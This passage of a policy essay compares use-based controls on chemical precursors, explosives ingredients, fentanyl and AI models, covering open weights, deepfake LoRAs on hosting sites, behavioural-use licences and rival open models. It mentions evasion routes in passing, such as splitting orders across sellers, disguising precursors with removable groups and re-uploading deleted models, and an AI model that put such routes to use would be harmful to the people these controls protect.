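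Gomes would rather let weights circulate and put controls in the hardware, using chips that record and verify the training and use of large models. That could work for models that need a data centre, once enough of the new chips are in use, but it would not affect a model that runs on an existing phone. He also accepts that restrictions displace less activity when people have a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored service. DeepSeek's policy allows for such an alternative, since it approves hosted access separately from publication. But a foreign government that wanted open weights to keep its citizens' records off Chinese servers would not accept hosted access as a substitute.

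## Precursor chemicals: tracking goods that are mostly used lawfully

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and textile dyeing, but it can also be used to make mustard gas, which makes it a precursor of that weapon. Banning it would close dye works to stop a handful of buyers, and a seller cannot tell from the product which buyers intend to make weapons. Governments have regulated precursors for decades, so researchers have been able to measure what the rules achieved, which nobody can yet do for open model weights.

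### Chemical weapons and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, has 193 member states and is enforced by the OPCW in The Hague. It defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list of poisons. Toxic chemicals and their precursors are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

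This is an intended-use test, but the second condition makes it harder to evade. Suppose a government says it holds 500 tonnes of a precursor for its dye industry, which uses five tonnes a year. Inspectors don't need direct evidence of intent, because the quantity is inconsistent with the stated purpose.

The criterion also covers chemicals that are not on the Convention's lists. Chlorine is unlisted because factories and waterworks use it everywhere, but OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped it on towns, which made it a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was also unlisted at the time. Member states added that group of agents in 2019, but using one to poison people was already a violation.

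Such a broad definition is flawed because it has no lower limit. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the car and letterbox of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American statute that implements the Convention and uses nearly the same definition. In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for her, and the majority held that the statute did not cover an ordinary local assault. The Chief Justice pointed out that the prosecutors' reading would also cover a parent who considers killing the children's goldfish with vinegar.

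Inspectors cannot visit everyone who owns common chemicals, so the Chemical Weapons Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine who must report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and whom it inspects.

| Schedule | Chemicals | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents with few other uses, such as sarin and mustard gas | At most one tonne per country, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
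| 2 | Risky chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol | For thiodiglycol, plants report above one tonne a year and face inspection above ten; no exports to non-members |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, used in plastics | Producers report above 30 tonnes a year and face inspection above 200; exports to non-members need an end-use certificate |

The lists therefore guide inspections, while the criterion determines what is illegal. An unlisted chemical is exempt from routine reporting but still subject to the ban. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but none did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

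### What Frans van Anraat knew

Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat supplied Saddam Hussein's government with more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. He bought it in the United States and Japan and sold it through companies in several countries. Iraq used it to make mustard gas, which it deployed against Iranians and against Kurds in northern Iraq. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he was Iraq's only supplier after 1984. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not yet exist, and Disarmament Insight's *War crimes* (2009) notes that Dutch law required no special export licence for thiodiglycol until early 1985. Prosecutors instead charged him as an accomplice to genocide and war crimes.

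Van Anraat admitted the sales but said he thought the chemicals were for the textile industry. Prosecutors answered that he had shipped them under labels like "flame retardants", and several witnesses, including a Japanese business associate, testified that he knew they could be put to lethal use, the Taipei Times (2005) reported. According to Disarmament Insight, the appeal court also found that Iraq could not have used so much thiodiglycol for civilian purposes. The court attributed 1,116 tonnes to him, which arrived in 20 deliveries averaging about 56 tonnes. An average delivery was more than five times the annual amount that would now make a factory subject to inspection.

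The trial court found that van Anraat was aware that thiodiglycol could be used to make poison gas and that there was a reasonable chance Iraq would use the gas in attacks, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Corporate Complicity & Legal Accountability* (2008). The appeal court went further in 2007. It found that he knew his supplies were going into mustard gas, in a country fighting a long war, and that Iraq had already used such gas, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The court concluded that he was therefore "very aware" that Iraq would, in the ordinary course of events, use it again.

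Prosecutors did not have to prove that Frans van Anraat wanted anyone gassed, and the appeal court assumed that he had acted only for money. His conviction required him to know what Iraq would do with the chemical, roughly the "knowledge" that American export law requires, but not all of Iraq's reasons for doing it. The trial and appeal courts both acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of an intention to destroy the Kurds as a group. The trial court sentenced him to 15 years, the appeal court raised this to 17, and the Supreme Court took off six months because the proceedings had lasted so long.

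A second difficulty in such cases is linking one supplier to one crime. Under Dutch law, an accomplice's help need only have made the crime easier, even if it was not indispensable. Sluiter and Yau (2019), in *Aiding and abetting and causation in the commission of international crimes*, describe a dispute among legal philosophers over whether even this requirement is too strict. Some hold that a person who made no difference to the harm should not be guilty as an accomplice, while others hold that knowingly adding to the risk can be enough. The difference matters when several dealers arm the same militia, since it may be nearly impossible to prove whose weapons were used in a particular massacre. The link was much easier to prove in Van Anraat's case because he was the sole supplier.

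The need to link the chemical to its use became a serious obstacle when the state tried to take his profits. Under the law that applied, The Hague District Court (2010) could take only his profit on thiodiglycol that ended up in munitions used in nine proven attacks. The judges had to estimate the number of bombs from witnesses' memories of aircraft, assuming two gas bombs per plane, which gave 16 for the attack on Halabja. Iraq had filled about 17,500 bombs and 70,000 artillery shells with mustard gas. Prosecutors had asked for nearly €1.09 million, but the court ordered him to pay €3,493. A rule that depends on tracing actual use can therefore recover almost nothing, even from a convicted sole supplier.

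### American drug-precursor law

American law tries to stop the sale of chemicals to makers of illegal drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) supervises two lists of chemicals used to make these drugs. List I contains the more important ingredients, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are used in asthma and cold medicines and also in methamphetamine. List II is mainly solvents and other common chemicals. In a notice, DEA (2025) reminds businesses that ephedrine and pseudoephedrine remain on List I whether in bulk or in finished tablets.

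The duties depend on the chemical and the size of the deal:

- Companies that distribute, import or export List I chemicals must register with DEA, which can refuse or revoke a registration.
- A deal in a listed chemical is a "regulated transaction" above a set threshold. For acetone, a common solvent, the domestic threshold is 50 gallons or 150 kilograms, counting all of a customer's purchases in a month. Some chemicals have no threshold, so every deal counts.
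- For regulated transactions, the seller must check the customer's identity and keep records for two years.
- The seller must report extraordinary quantities, unusual methods of payment or delivery, and any other circumstance that it believes may point to illegal use. It must also report unusual losses.

The thresholds apply to a buyer's total purchases from one seller in a month, so a buyer cannot avoid them by placing ten small orders with the same seller, though ten orders with ten sellers might work. DEA's *Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products are used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture* tells handlers to know their customers so that they do not become "an unwitting supplier" to a secret laboratory.

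The criminal offence has a higher standard than the reporting duty. A person who distributes a listed chemical "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that somebody will make an illegal drug with it faces up to 20 years in prison if the chemical is on List I. Federal appeals courts disagree about what "reasonable cause to believe" means. The court based in Denver has read it as close to actual knowledge, judged from the defendant's own point of view. The court for the western states has let juries consider what a reasonable person would have believed, which puts careless shopkeepers there at greater risk of conviction.

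DEA can also stop an import without showing that anyone is at fault. In one case it suspended a shipment of 3,000 kilograms of ephedrine from India to PDK Laboratories in New York State. DEA explained in its order that products made from PDK's earlier imports had turned up at methamphetamine laboratories and dump sites, so the new chemical "may be diverted". DEA could use evidence of past use to predict the next use only because methamphetamine makers leave empty packaging behind.

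The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 limits each customer to 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month and requires proof of identity, according to *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*. Oregon went further by requiring a prescription in 2006, as did Mississippi in 2010. The Act also requires shops to keep a register of buyers and secure their stock, and it limits imports of methamphetamine ingredients, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine*.

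### Explosives precursors in Europe

The EU's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, uses concentration limits to restrict public access to chemicals that most buyers use lawfully but a few use to make bombs. Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide, a bleach and disinfectant, at up to 12 per cent strength. Between 12 and 35 per cent, members of the public need a licence, which member states may choose to offer. Above 35 per cent, members of the public may not have it. The regulation sets similar limits for several acids, nitromethane (a fuel for model engines) and other substances.

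An authority deciding on a licence must consider whether the applicant needs the product, whether a weaker one would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Businesses and farmers can buy the stronger products without a licence, but the seller must check who they are, what trade they are in and what they intend to do with the chemical, and keep the answers for 18 months. If a regular customer's purchases don't change much, the seller needs to repeat the check only once a year.

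The substances on a second list, which includes acetone and several fertiliser ingredients, have no limit on strength. Sellers of anything on either list must watch for suspicious behaviour, and so, to some extent, must online marketplaces. The regulation's examples include a customer who is vague about the intended use, wants unusual quantities or combinations, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Sellers must report a suspicious transaction to the authorities within 24 hours, even if they refuse the sale, and must report significant thefts within the same time.

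The limits on strength make the reports more useful. Suppose shops sell a chemical 1,000,000 times a year, ten of those sales are to people planning a bomb, and staff report 80 per cent of the planners and one in a thousand of everyone else. The police receive about 1,008 reports, eight of them about planners. If weak versions are exempt and only 20,000 sales of the strong version remain, including the ten to planners, the police receive about 28 reports, still including those eight. A national police force could follow up 1,008 reports, but its officers would stay attentive only with the smaller number.

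Such a system can fail at the follow-up stage. Before the EU had any law of this kind, Anders Behring Breivik registered a farm business in Norway and ordered six tonnes of fertiliser through it, some of which he used in the bomb he exploded in Oslo in July 2011. Customs officials had sent his name to the security service months earlier because of a small purchase from a Polish chemical supplier, but the service took no action before the attack. The EU regulation would have required the seller to check that his farm was a business, and the farm was registered as one.

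### Cutting off methamphetamine's ingredients

The best evidence on whether precursor controls work comes from an American operation in 1995. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*, methamphetamine makers switched to pseudoephedrine when the DEA began to require detailed sales records for ephedrine. Pseudoephedrine was in more than 100 non-prescription pills, whose manufacturers did not have to record their customers. A family with three shops in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine between August 1994 and June 1995, enough to supply about four million people for a month under the later limit of 9 grams each.

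In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors used by US methamphetamine makers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Felony methamphetamine arrests halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

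The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. The operation still kept some people out of hospital in the meantime, which is a large benefit for action against two companies. The recovery suggests that a successful cut in supply works for about a year, until drug makers find other suppliers.

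Later controls on retail sales had a narrower effect. State restrictions on non-prescription sales reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, but researchers found no change in consumption or drug arrests, apparently because people could buy methamphetamine made elsewhere. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker similarly found that prescription-only laws can reduce the number of small domestic laboratories but had no detectable effect on the price of the drug. Having fewer small laboratories is still useful, because they catch fire and contaminate the houses they are in. But the laws were meant to reduce the amount of methamphetamine, and they required lawful buyers to queue, show identification and, in two states, see a doctor.

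Much of the production moved to Mexico. When Mexico in turn banned most pseudoephedrine around 2008, large producers there switched to a recipe that does not use it. By the mid-2010s, nearly all the methamphetamine that the DEA sampled was made this way, and the drug was purer than before.

### Fentanyl and unlisted ingredients

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid many times stronger than heroin, has gone through the same cycle faster. In May 2019 China, where much of the illicit supply came from, banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class instead of one at a time. Chinese sellers then shifted from mailing the finished drug to supplying ingredients to Mexican gangs. A UN commission had put the two best-known ingredients under international control in 2017, so traffickers turned to the chemicals used to make those ingredients. The commission listed three more chemicals in 2022 and two in 2024.

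Traffickers also disguise listed chemicals by attaching a small group of atoms, which can make the chemical legally a different substance. The buyer removes the group after delivery. Regulators have responded by listing families of related chemicals together. In May 2023 DEA listed 4-piperidone, a fentanyl ingredient, along with classes of its derivatives, and in 2024 the UN commission added two groups of closely related amphetamine precursors.

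Family listing is a compromise between an ordinary list and the Chemical Weapons Convention's criterion. An importer can still check whether a product is covered without guessing at anyone's purpose, and traffickers lose the easiest ways around the rule. The drawback is that the family includes chemicals that no trafficker has ever used and that a drug company might want. Listing can also extend only so far back in the recipe, because each earlier step uses chemicals that are more common in industry and have more lawful buyers. Eventually only the general rule against supplying something for a crime applies, and the prosecutor must again prove what the seller knew.

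In November 2025 China began to regulate by destination instead, requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. Like the American rule on chips for Malaysia, this rule is easy for customs officers to apply, but a trader can evade it by shipping to another country first.

### Did the controls reduce the fentanyl supply?

American deaths from opioids fell from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024, according to *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, suggest that a shortage of the drug explains a substantial part of the fall. They combined American and Canadian government data with discussions on Reddit. The purity of fentanyl powder seized by American police fell from about 25 per cent in 2023 to 11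 per cent by the end of 2024. Users' mentions of shortages jumped in mid-2023, and deaths in Canada began to fall at about the same time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The comparison is useful because Canada's drug policies are very different from America's, but its criminals also get ingredients from China. Peter Reuter, one of the researchers, told Hille of the Baltimore Sun that they were "reasonably sure that something has happened to the precursor chemical supply from China".

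Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, repeated the purity analysis for four regions of the United States. Deaths mostly fell while purity was rising, whereas they should have risen if purity drives deaths.

| Region | Change in monthly death rate, July 2022 to September 2023, as purity doubled | Change, October 2023 to September 2024, as purity halved |
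|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Dasgupta and colleagues also tested whether the original correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths was meaningful. Two series that rise and fall over the same years will correlate even if they are unrelated. Overdose deaths correlated more strongly with consumer price inflation (0.63) and, inversely, with consumer confidence (−0.73), though neither directly causes them. The researchers think that wider use of naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses), more treatment, changes in how people take drugs, and fewer new users probably all contributed to the fall in deaths.

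This greatly weakens the purity evidence, but it does not rule out a shortage. In 2023 DEA's laboratories concentrated on seizures of more than 800 grams, which are wholesale and tend to be purer, so part of the apparent rise in purity may come from a change in what the laboratories tested. If so, the data are no better as evidence against a shortage than as evidence for one. The regional tests also covered only 12 to 15 months each and used one national purity figure for every region. The Reddit posts do not depend on DEA's figures, and neither do the falling fentanyl concentrations in the urine of people entering methadone treatment in Chicago.

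The evidence that precursor controls caused the shortage is weaker still. China's controls on three important ingredients took effect in September 2024, more than a year after deaths began to fall. If Chinese action caused the shortage, it must have been earlier and less formal, such as police pressure on sellers, which outsiders know little about. For the 1995 intervention, by contrast, researchers knew the date, the two companies involved and their market share, and the price tripled within months.

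### What precursor controls rely on

Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success of the 1995 operation to the small number of suppliers. They warn, in a conclusion quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, that this success "may be difficult to replicate" for drugs with less centralised sources. Authorities can close two firms in a day, but tens of thousands of firms make or trade chemicals in China. The University of Virginia's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) recommends concentrating on the chokepoints in the fentanyl chain, which is sensible if those chokepoints don't change.

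Physical quantity provides much of the evidence of purpose. It was used as evidence to convict Van Anraat, it triggers the American reports, and it is part of the Convention's definition. Dyers, farmers and pharmacies buy predictable amounts, so a customer who wants fifty times as much stands out. A seller who has supplied a paint factory for six years also knows what a normal order looks like, which is why the EU lets sellers check such a customer only once a year. The seller has no such history for a new customer who orders once and disappears.

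Chemicals also get used up. A laboratory that runs out of pseudoephedrine has to buy more, which gives sellers and police another chance to notice it. Iraq needed 20 deliveries from Van Anraat, and the supply could have been stopped at any of them. Fewer drug users went to hospital in 1995 because the laboratories had only small stocks.

Fentanyl weakens the first of these supports because it is so potent. An American government commission estimated in 2022 that illicit users in the United States consume only a few tonnes of pure fentanyl a year. That is much less than the 37 tonnes of pseudoephedrine that one Californian family sold in ten months. The ingredients for a few tonnes of fentanyl are hard to spot among the ordinary cargo of a large port, and an order for a few kilograms looks like any other small order for laboratory supplies.

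## What makes a use-based rule enforceable

A rule about downstream use works only if someone can detect the harmful use and respond to it. Chemical regulators can often do both, because unusual orders stand out and buyers have to reorder, but a user can download model weights once and keep them indefinitely.

### Six conditions

To enforce a use-based rule, a regulator has to know who supplied an item and who received it. The transfer has to leave a record, and somebody has to be able to detect the use. The authorities also need a way to cut off supply, and the misuser must not have an easy substitute. In the table, "partly" means the condition holds for some suppliers, users or stages but not others.

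| Item | Supplier known | Recipient known | Transfer recorded | Use detectable | Supply can be cut off | Substitutes scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips (export control) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Pathogen research (research oversight) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Precursor chemicals | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Published dataset | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
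| Open weights | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Hosted model | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Research tool | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

A use-based rule is easier to enforce when suppliers can be identified. Few companies make advanced chips, scientists sign their grant applications, and a hosted model has a provider that bills its users. Makers of research tools usually put their names on them because they want customers or citations. The DEA registers American distributors of drug precursors, but tens of thousands of firms make or trade chemicals in China. Original dataset makers such as LAION and large developers of open weights are easy to find, but many of the people who circulate altered datasets or modify the models are not.

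Nobody has a list of everyone who holds a public dataset or open model weights. A chip seller knows its buyer but may not know which company is behind it, and a front business can pass a chemical seller's identity check. A laboratory knows who requested its virus samples but not who read its papers. The provider of a hosted model has an account name and often a payment card, but either may belong to someone else. The vendor of a commercial security tool can vet its buyers, but someone who releases a free one can't vet its users.

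A use-based rule is easier to enforce when transfers and use leave records. Chip shipments produce invoices, serial numbers and customs forms, which investigators can compare, though smugglers can forge them. American sellers of precursors must record regulated transactions, and the provider of a hosted model can log every request. A laboratory needs paperwork to send a virus to another laboratory, but not to email the method. Websites can log downloads of datasets, weights and free tools, but not the copies people pass to one another.

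A use-based rule is enforceable only if someone can detect the prohibited use. Open weights fail this condition because anyone can run them on a disconnected computer. Inspectors can count the chips in a building but cannot easily see what the chips are calculating. A university committee can check its own scientists' work on a virus, but not what readers do with the results. Unusual quantities reveal some misuse of chemicals, and academic papers and training summaries reveal some uses of a dataset. The provider of a hosted model sees each request but not what the customer does with the answer. A vulnerability scanner leaves traces on the network it probes, but a protein-design tool may leave none until somebody orders the DNA.

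A use-based rule is easier to enforce when a supplier can cut off users who break it. A chip maker can refuse the next order, drug makers run out of chemicals and have to buy more, and the provider of a hosted model can close an account. A funder can stop an experiment but cannot recall a published result. The vendor of a research tool can end a customer's licence, although pirated copies keep working. Withdrawing a dataset or a set of weights removes only the official copy.

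A use-based rule is easier to enforce when the restricted item has few substitutes. The most advanced chips, measurements of dangerous viruses and specialised models for designing viruses are hard to replace, while web photographs and vulnerability scanners are easy to replace. Few laboratories can do hazardous virus work, but a privately funded one may do what a university may not. Methamphetamine makers found other suppliers and then another recipe. Rival developers keep publishing open-weight models of similar ability, which catch up with a given hosted model after some months.

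A rule that fails one condition can stop little misuse even if it meets the others. Suppose 100 people misuse a hosted model, and the provider identifies 50 of them and closes their accounts. If 40 of those 50 switch to an open model, the rule has stopped 10 people. If the provider identified all 100 and the same share switched, the rule would stop 20. If it still identified only 50 but just 20 of them had a substitute, the rule would stop 30.

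### From a dataset to a harmful image

How well an item meets these conditions can change as it passes along a chain of handovers. Suppose a woman with a few thousand Instagram followers finds sexual images of herself on a website, and the software that made them can be traced back to LAION-5B, an index of images on the web. This case is hypothetical, but each kind of handover in it happens in practice.

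1. **Dataset to developer.** A company trains an image generator on the index. A regulator could learn who made the index and, if the company discloses its training data, who used it. LAION could correct the index and the company could delete its copy. Neither would have any reason to connect this step with the woman, whose photographs may not even be in the data.

2. **Developer to the public.** The company publishes the weights. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, reported that one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face. A regulator could ask the company for its safety tests and the site for its download logs. Before publication the company could still withhold everything, but afterwards it could remove only the official copy.

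3. **Modifier to hosting site.** A stranger makes a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what a model produces while leaving its original weights alone. He needs about 20 pictures of the woman, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and perhaps 15 minutes. A regulator would learn nothing while he worked at home. Once he uploads the file to Civitai, a site for sharing image models, the site has his account details and a file that probably carries the woman's name. If it acts quickly, it can delete the only public copy.

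4. **One site to another.** Civitai deletes the file, but somebody has saved it and uploads it to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users did this with more than 5,000 models in 2025, under names such as "Test model". A separate website let people look up a deleted model and find its new address. The reporter traced the copies with a list that two University of Zurich researchers had compiled, which included each file's hash, or digital fingerprint. A regulator with that list could have asked Hugging Face to search for matches. It would have worked only for exact copies, since changing even a trivial part of a file changes its hash.

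5. **Hosting site to user.** A man downloads the file and makes the images on his own computer. The site may have his internet address, but it can't see what he makes or take the file back. The police could search his computer if somebody gave them a reason to.

6. **User to website.** He posts the images, and the harm is finally visible to everyone. Prosecutors can close the website. According to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026), Manhattan's district attorney did this in September to sites with fake sexual images of about 1,200 people. Seizing a site does not delete the images that visitors have saved.

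The best place for a rule is the third handover, when the file is uploaded. At that point, a company with a name and address can see that the file is about a particular person, and there may be only one public copy to remove. The makers could foresee earlier that abuse would happen, but not who would commit it or against whom, and after the upload the copies multiply.

### Licences that forbid uses

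A developer can also try to attach conditions to the model through a "behavioural-use" licence, which lets people download and modify it but forbids listed uses, such as spreading disinformation or making malware. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12.1 per cent of the licensed models had a behavioural-use licence, and 61.5 per cent had an ordinary open-source one. The paper describes tools for checking whether users comply as "severely lacking". Existing software can often detect that a program contains licensed code, but not that a customer is using the program to deceive people.

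Many use conditions disappear from licences as models are passed downstream. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of models with those of the applications built on them, and found that 35.5 per cent of these handovers replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. A chain may have several handovers, and if each had a one-in-three chance of dropping the conditions, only about 30 per cent of chains would still carry them after three.

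Conditions that survive may still be unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that an ordinary open-source licence relies on copyright. Somebody who breaks its terms loses permission to copy the code, and the owner can sue. Model weights are numbers that a training program produces, and they may not qualify for copyright. If they don't, the developer has no permission to withdraw and must rely on contract law, which binds only the people who agreed to the contract. Someone who gets the file from a friend or a second website may not have agreed to any contract.

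Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce their use terms by early 2025. Meta has reportedly since taken legal action over Heretic, a project that uses its Llama models, although its claims are not fully public. Courts might well uphold a ban on impersonating people or writing malware, and Henderson and Lemley think such a ban has a better chance than one on competing with the developer. But they would prefer legislators to decide which uses are unlawful. A statute would bind everyone who has the file, whether or not they had seen the licence.

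The best-known test of such a licence came in June 2024, when six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, published a paper describing ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting command decisions. They had built it on Llama 2 13B, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that Meta called the use "unauthorized" but had limited ways to enforce its terms. Meta had no account to close and could not recall the weights, and suing a Chinese military institute would have been close to pointless.

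The misuse came to light because the researchers published it. Nothing in the file or on Meta's computers revealed it, so a laboratory that didn't publish could have done the same work unnoticed. The misuse may not have mattered much. The team had trained the model on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta research executive called "a drop in the ocean". Meta also said that one outdated model was "irrelevant" given how much China was spending on AI, according to Pakistan Today. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but a tool that a military can easily replace is a poor target for a use restriction. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes* notes that Meta soon updated its terms and opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Until then, the military-use ban had kept out these agencies and contractors, who were the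 most likely to read it.

Licences work better when the user is a company with something to lose. Moonshot requires businesses and other large-scale users of its Kimi K3 model to buy a commercial licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). A cloud company that sells access to K3 has to advertise it, so Moonshot can find out and send a bill. Fraudsters are harder to find because they don't need to advertise.

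### Hosting sites as chokepoints

Most people get open models from a few websites, which can refuse or delete a file whatever its licence. On one of them, Civitai, Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by their makers, which in practice meant that they imitated identifiable people. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. In a narrower sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, which the researchers labelled by hand, 96 per cent of about 2,080 such models imitated women. Some of the people in the Civitai collection were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

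These figures measure the supply of models. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and a download does not prove that anyone made a sexual picture. Tags were also weak evidence of purpose, since 14.5 per cent of the models were tagged "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent were tagged "nude". Civitai's rules partly explain this. They banned sexual depictions of real people on the site, but a model could stay if its sample images were decent. Makers therefore had good reason to describe their models innocently and leave any sexual use to the user.

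Supply was also concentrated. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the celebrity models, and one had uploaded 975. Demand may be concentrated too. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), a study of 14 months of paid requests on Civitai, found that a fifth of requesters made about half of the requests, some of them for explicit deepfakes that the site prohibited. Closing the busiest accounts would take a site little effort, though it would not stop a determined person from opening another.

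Pressure from payment companies led Civitai to ban models of real people. The site lost its card processor in May 2025, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, and introduced the ban within days. It also cited new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Researchers later found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models. About 5,000 of these, or a tenth, turned up on Hugging Face, so the ban probably made most of them harder to find, although others may have survived elsewhere. Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted models of celebrities and pornography that July, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

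Payment companies can act much faster than a court, but they are not accountable to people whose lawful work is removed. Tensor.Art's restriction covered pornography that involved no real person. A statute with an appeal procedure would be slower but fairer to the people who make such work.

Hugging Face has been less thorough. Its policy already forbade sexual content made without consent when Transformer sent it a list of model addresses in July 2025, for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face removed only some of the models and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A year later, the non-profit AI Forensics tested "Spaces", the tools that people run on the site, for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Seven of the nine leading image editors undressed a computer-generated woman when the researchers typed a plain request. Only 3 per cent of the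 Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed signs of checking their output.

AI Forensics also ran its own image-editing Spaces to see what people asked for. About 73 per cent of requests were sexual, and 83 per cent of those sought to undress or sexualise somebody. The researchers used a language model to classify some of the material, and visitors to a few free image tools are not typical of Hugging Face's users. Even so, the figures make it hard for Hugging Face to argue that this use is a rare accident. In a July 2026 letter, a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited "foreseeable harm" and asked what review a tool went through before it became public.

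Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, presents these findings as a gap in the EU's ban on nudification systems, which she describes as aimed at apps. A running Space is probably an AI system too, so the ban's wording may well cover it, but finding whoever set it up is difficult in practice. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, report that Apple and Google have begun removing apps marketed for undressing people from their app stores, but that general face-swap apps can often do the same thing. A host that judges tools by their advertising will therefore mostly catch those that openly advertise this use.

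Testing what a tool does would be more reliable. Gomes puts the number of public models on Hugging Face at more than two million by 2025, far too many for people to examine. But Bouchaud and Faddoul's *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (2026) describes a prototype that tests Spaces automatically. Because nudity may be lawful, the prototype also has to check that the person in the output is the person in the original photograph. Spaces suit this test because they already run on Hugging Face's site. To test a file of weights, Hugging Face would have to load it, and with a LoRA it would first have to find the right base model.

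### Rival open models

Restricting one model achieves little if another of similar ability is free to download. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026). *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and reports that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Even if the gap is the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for hacking ability, restricting one American model delays access to similar abilities only for a limited time.

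A model as large as K3 is a substitute only for people who can run it. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $540,000, not counting a building or electricity. Most users would therefore go through a hosting company, which could keep records and close accounts.

But publishing a model's weights also increases the number of companies that can host it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not. A user banned by one host can open an account with another, unless the hosts share information about misuse, as banks do about some kinds of fraud.

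Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, describes a dispute in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should prohibit Chinese open models. A ban could be enforced against American cloud companies and their business customers, who sign contracts and fear fines. It would do much less to stop a criminal who downloads a smaller model from a foreign site. The ban may be enough if the aim is to stop companies from depending on Chinese suppliers, but as a measure against misuse, it would mostly restrict people who were not misusing the models.

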